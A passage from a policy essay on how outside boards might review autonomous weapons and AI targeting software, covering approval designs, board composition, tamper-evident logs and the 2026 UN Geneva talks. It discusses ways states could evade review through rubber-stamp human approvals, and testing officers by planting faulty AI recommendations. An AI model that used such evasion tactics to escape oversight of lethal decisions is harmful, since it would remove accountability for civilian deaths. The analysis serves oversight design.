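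With class approval, the board permits a kind of attack without seeing the individual targets. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, lists limits that such a permission could include: the types of target, the duration, the area, and the number of attacks the weapon may make by itself. The last limit matters because the chance of a wrongful attack rises with the number allowed. If, for illustration, 5% of attacks are wrong and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 23% for five attacks and 87% for forty. A weapon that misidentifies one truck will probably also misidentify the next one of the same kind, which is another reason to cap the number of attacks.

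In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Unlike these, a bus that carried soldiers yesterday may carry civilians today. This restriction would make target classes much safer to approve, though it would not have protected the covered truck by the workshops, which the drone's software misidentified as a launcher.

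Prior review needs an emergency exception, and whether the design works depends largely on how that exception is worded. British agencies can label a surveillance warrant urgent and act before review. A narrower rule would define an emergency by facts the board can check later, such as whether the target was firing or about to fire. Every use would go to the board within three days, and a unit that misused the exception would lose it for a month. If the board did not decide in time, strikes that might widen a war would stay on hold.

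For sampled review, the cost of a slow answer is easy to estimate:

wrongful attacks before suspension = attacks a day × share that are wrong × days until the result

If there are 250 attacks a day and 2% of them are wrongful, 25 wrongful attacks occur during a five-day wait and 125 during a 25-day wait. A small sample that is finished quickly may therefore save more lives than a large one that measures the error rate precisely.

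A list of names from a hospital or a monitoring group could be enough to open an incident investigation. The investigation should not depend on the attacker's count of the dead, because the attacker may take months to admit a strike.

### Four decisions under each design

| Design | List of 1,000 fixed targets | Drone that has lost contact | Missile interception | AI advice to strike across a border |
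|---|---|---|---|---|
| System approval | Tests whether software notices outdated records | Sets what the drone may do alone | Sets when crews may use automatic fire | Tests whether the advice changes when staff repeat the question |
| Class approval | Clears sites with recently checked records | Limits area, time and targets before launch | Clears automatic fire in closed airspace | Too dangerous to clear in advance |
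| Prior review | Feasible for the riskiest tenth | Impossible after contact is lost | Impossible | Feasible if the government can wait |
| Sampled review | Gives an error rate after the first wave | Only if the log survives | Can often cover every case | Too few cases to sample |
| Incident investigation | Works if the attacker opens its files | Relies on debris and witnesses | Has good radar records | May start only after a war has begun |

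A board of 15 people that finishes 12 cases a day would need 83 days to review the whole target list, but just over eight days to review the riskiest 100 targets. The board could use class approval to sort the list. For example, it could clear buildings whose records analysts had compared with new images in the past 90 days, and send the rest to prior review. Under that rule, the Minab school would have gone to prior review instead of being cleared with the rest of the naval base.

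Sampling suits this list less well. The same board could check 60 strikes in five days, which gives a 70% chance of finding at least one error if 2% of the strikes are wrong and reviewers recognise every error. Most of the attacks on the list would be over by then.

Drone attacks are hard to review afterward because many attack drones destroy themselves and their logs on impact, and a drone that has lost its link cannot send its log first. A board that sampled only the drones that returned would mostly study missions in which nothing was attacked, which would make the drones' record look better than it is. The board's useful decisions therefore come before launch. System approval could require the drone to turn back when the link fails unless a person has already marked the particular object to attack. Class approval could set the area and time for missions where the armed force wants more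 freedom than that.

In air defence, outsiders have no time to review an interception beforehand, but the records are good because the battery and its computers normally survive the engagement. The Patriots in Iraq fired at only eleven targets in 2003, so a board could have examined every case. After a Patriot shot down a Tornado in March, the board might have asked why the definition of an anti-radiation missile was so broad. It is doubtful that a review would have finished and changed anything before a Patriot shot down an F/A-18 in early April, less than two weeks later, but it was possible.

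For the last case, suppose gunmen kill soldiers at a border post, and software recommends bombing a camp across the border within six hours. A board could check whether anything links the gunmen to the camp, whether people still use the camp, and whether the software gives the same recommendation when run again. It would be no better placed than the government to judge whether the bombing would deter another attack. Prior review fits this decision best, because such decisions are rare and a camp seldom moves overnight, but it is also the one on which a government would least like to consult foreigners. Standing permission for such strikes would be worse than having no board, because it would remove the pause before a strike and make the strike seem approved.

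Since software only proposes this strike and a leader orders it, a rule limited to AI-only decisions would not reach it.

### Adding a human in name only

A state could exploit that limit by adding a screen and an officer to a weapon that attacks by itself and therefore falls under the rule. The officer presses a button for each target after two or three seconds. The weapon attacks the same targets as before, but the log now records a human approval, so each decision counts as AI-proposed and the board cannot review it.

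Some designs require less human review. The software might attack unless an officer objects within ten seconds, or the officer might approve "all artillery in the valley" once each morning. Governments could defend these arrangements with language from the UN talks in Geneva. After the experts finished in September 2026, Italy's delegate said that the agreed text recognises human judgement and control exercised "directly or indirectly", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Türkiye said for the record that control does not mean constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use.

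The same talks also produced two useful defences against evasion. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired them, explained on 4 September that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or primary function, according to a United Nations transcript. If a board's remit followed that definition, it would cover a missile battery with an automatic mode even while an officer was firing it. In den Bosch also distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have picked out and a category within which the system chooses for itself. The Pentagon's directive makes a similar distinction. The morning approval of all artillery in the valley would count as approval of a category, because the system would still choose the targets.

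Neither defence works for software that only recommends. A program that ranks buildings as targets cannot attack anything, so a definition based on the ability to attack excludes it, even if people approve its list mechanically.

For such programs the board would have to test the approvals themselves. It could plant faulty recommendations among the real ones, with a safeguard that cancels them before any order goes out. An officer who reviews recommendations properly but misses 40% of planted errors would miss five in a row only about 1% of the time. An officer who misses all five is almost certainly not looking, or cannot see the information that would reveal the errors. Either would justify treating the approvals as meaningless. Commanders will dislike false targets in a live system, however, and officers may learn to recognise the plants. Running the test in exercises avoids the first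 problem, but officers may take more care in an exercise than three weeks into a war.

Another remedy is to define the trigger for review without reference to AI. If reliance on old records triggered the review, as the Minab case suggests it should, a state would gain nothing by adding a button for human approval. But governments would have to let the board review ordinary human decisions as well.

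### Who sits on the board

If each state nominates its own members, governments are more likely to accept the board and share information with it, but they are also likely to nominate people who will protect the government that chose them. The panel that reviewed coalition air strikes in Yemen shows how serious this bias can be when all the nominating states are on the same side.

Drawing panels by lot from a vetted list makes it harder to arrange a friendly verdict, especially if the draw takes place only after a case arrives. But a simple lottery can produce lopsided panels. Suppose a list has 30 names, ten from each of two rival states and ten from neutral neighbours, and the board draws five. The chance that one particular rival gets at least three seats is

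[C(10,3) × C(20,2) + C(10,4) × C(20,1) + C(10,5)] ÷ C(30,5) ≈ 19%

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. The chance that either rival has a majority is therefore about 38%. Drawing one member from each rival and three from the neutral states removes the risk. The board should also draw separately from its lawyers, image analysts and local experts, or it will sometimes seat five lawyers.

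Vetting also lets governments influence who sits on a board. If ten states may each strike three names from a list of 40, together they can remove 30 people and leave only candidates to whom no state objects. Allowing each state a single objection would do less damage, since at most ten people could be removed.

Members from rival states pose a problem of trust even when they are honest. India would not show a Pakistani expert the targets of a planned attack, nor would Pakistan show an Indian expert its own. Seating rivals on panels that approve weapons in peacetime is not clearly safer, because the secrets those panels see last longer. A target list loses most of its value once the attack is over, whereas a weakness in a radar stays useful to an enemy until engineers fix it. Rivals can sit together most safely on incident investigations, because the attack has already happened, and this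 is also where each side most wants to watch the other. The three neutral members will often decide such cases, since each rival's member may side with their own state.

A government that can recall its nominee can do so halfway through a case. If members served one long, nonrenewable term, perhaps six years, they would not need to please anyone to be reappointed. The other members could remove a colleague for listed reasons, such as leaking secrets or hiding payments. On a board of 15, a two-thirds rule would require ten of the other 14 votes. That would stop a small group from expelling a critic, but it would also let a bloc of five protect a member who had leaked secrets.

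Pay affects judgement too. A fee for each case encourages members to rush, and a daily fee encourages them to delay, so a salary seems best, paid from a fund that governments fill several years ahead. Because a salary does not protect a member whose next job depends on the defence ministry, members might agree not to work for an armed force or arms maker for some years after leaving the board, with compensation for the lost income. No rule can fully protect an expert whose family lives under the government being reviewed, and in some regions that alone would be a reason to prefer members who live abroad.

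### Access to secret evidence

The simplest way to show a board secret material is to give its members security clearance. They can then read complete files quickly, which prior review requires. But the state that grants clearance can refuse it to people it finds inconvenient, or withdraw it during a dispute. A neutral country could do the background checks instead, if the armed force accepted the result.

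Alternatively, members could inspect the evidence on the military's premises and take nothing away. Australia's adviser on the World Central Kitchen strikes worked roughly this way, watching drone footage that Israel chose to show. For software, the board could bring its own test images, run them on the military's machines and leave with only the scores. It would not need the source code, which is an advantage because Türkiye also stated in Geneva that nothing in the agreed text should require states to share source code or training data. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the program on the test machine was the one in use.

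Sealed logs make the smallest demand on a state during a war. The weapon or targeting program writes a record of each decision, and software computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the record. Changing even one character of the record gives a different fingerprint. To stop anyone from quietly deleting an entry, each fingerprint also includes the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i − 1), record i)

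Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the fingerprint of the i-th record. The armed force sends only fingerprints to the board. Months later the board opens the records, recomputes the chain and checks it against those fingerprints.

Sending a fingerprint for every decision would show how busy the targeting staff were, and a sudden rise could reveal an attack. The force could instead send one fingerprint every hour, even if nothing had happened, covering everything in that hour. This largely addresses the concern that an outside body with access to logs could see how many targets a state was preparing.

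The method proves only that nobody has altered the records since they were sealed. The records could still be false or incomplete, so engineers would have to test the recorder as part of system approval. A state could also destroy the records and claim that they were lost in a fire. A third party could hold an encrypted copy that opens only with keys held by both the state and the board. This would protect against accidental loss, but the state could still refuse to use its key. The rules could say that the board will assume that any record it cannot open would have counted against the state. That is harsh on a force that really has lost its data, but without such a rule, states might destroy or withhold any record that would damage them.

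A sampled review that has to finish in five days cannot use logs that stay sealed for six months. It therefore needs either on-site inspection or board members with security clearance, which makes it more intrusive than an investigation, although it sounds milder.

### What states agreed in Geneva

Governments hold their main talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

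The convention's expert group ended three years of work on the night of 4 September 2026 by agreeing on a non-binding list of "elements" for a future instrument. A week later, In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the elements define autonomous weapons, confirm that the laws of war apply to these weapons, require control and human judgement, and cover ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

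In den Bosch's summary does not mention outside review, and the drafts leave checking to each state. The December 2025 version has states carry out their own legal reviews and encourages them to exchange practices voluntarily. It also calls for "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate possible violations. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair clarified in early September that these mechanisms cover a state's own use of the weapons, not incidents involving other states. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that on 3 September he shortened what appears to be the same paragraph so that it would include what was needed "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". Even the ICRC, which wanted stricter rules than the draft's, did not ask for an outside review body.

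Changes made on the last night of talks also made later review harder. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Traceability matters most to a board because, if nobody can reconstruct what a weapon detected and why it attacked, reviewers have only physical evidence from the site and witness accounts.

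The convention's members met again in November to decide what to do with the elements. Early on 21 November they agreed on two more years of work, but not on negotiating a treaty. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the states settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reports. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, adds that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting treaty negotiations at once.

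About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. In October, 163 countries had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument (Anews). Supporters could start negotiations in the Assembly, which can act by majority vote, but the states with the most advanced weapons might then stay away.

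The main powers' statements at the September preparatory meeting show how far each is from accepting outside reviewers. Russia said states should choose the forms and methods of human control for themselves. The United States wanted several more years of expert discussion, with voluntary exchanges between states about how they apply the law. China supported developing rules by consensus without saying whether they should be binding. India wanted states to discuss how they carry out the agreed elements at home, and warned against stigmatising new technology. Britain asked for a mandate with broad support. France could accept treaty negotiations but was ready to compromise.

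The American and Indian interest in exchanging practices comes closest to an opening for system approval. One state could describe to others how it tested a weapon and answer their questions. This would be a very weak form of approval, since the other states could not refuse anything and the presenting state could leave out embarrassing details. Still, France and the United States both listed the review of modified weapons as unresolved, so the experts will probably return to the subject by 2028.

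### The missing regional bodies

None of this gives regions a role. In 2024, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, took part in regional consultations among governments on military AI. These show that states will meet by region to discuss the subject, but they did not create a body that could inspect a weapon or examine a strike. States' willingness to discuss principles is also weak evidence that they would open their files to their neighbours.

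UNIDIR's other work may be more useful to a board in practice. During the September talks, it ran four workshops in which delegates applied the laws of war to realistic scenarios, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Experts from rival states could work through such invented cases together without revealing secrets, and the organisers would learn where the experts disagree, for example about proportionality, before such a disagreement affects a real case.

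Some governments would object to a regional board on principle. In September, India warned against parallel sets of rules, and South Africa and South Korea warned against splitting the work among several forums. A board that applied existing law would not write new rules, but two regional boards could still reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

### Whose consent each design needs

System approval requires cooperation from the armed forces and the weapon's maker, which may refuse to reveal commercial secrets. If the weapon came from abroad, the supplier's government may also have a say. Prior review requires far more cooperation. The head of government must accept that outsiders can delay a military order, which the constitution may not allow. Allies who supplied intelligence for the file usually control who may see it, so one ally's refusal could leave the board without much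 of the evidence.

An incident investigation needs consent from both the attacker, who holds the logs, and whoever controls the site and access to witnesses. It is hard to get both. Near Pryshyb, the separatists let investigators in. At Minab, Iran would have had reason to admit them, while the United States would have had reason to refuse access to its logs. After a strike on a hidden weapons store, the attacker might consent and the party controlling the site might refuse. States could give both kinds of consent in advance by treaty, as the members of the Fact-Finding Commission did, although they can later withdraw it, as Russia did.

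An agreement among neighbouring states would not bind an attacker from outside the region. A board founded by Iraq, Oman and Türkiye, for example, would have no right to see American files. A treaty between two neighbours could be written to take effect only once both had ratified it, so that neither would be bound alone.

Arms sales offer some leverage over states that would not volunteer for outside review. A paragraph in the December draft asked states not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The chair removed it in September because some delegations would not accept "shall" and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. A supplier could still require outside review in a sales contract, but might lose the sale to a competitor that does not require it.

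The smallest workable group might be a few states that buy the same drone. These states did not design it and need to know whether it works as advertised. A joint team could test it for less than each state would pay alone. The states would need the maker's permission, but not a consensus of 128 states.
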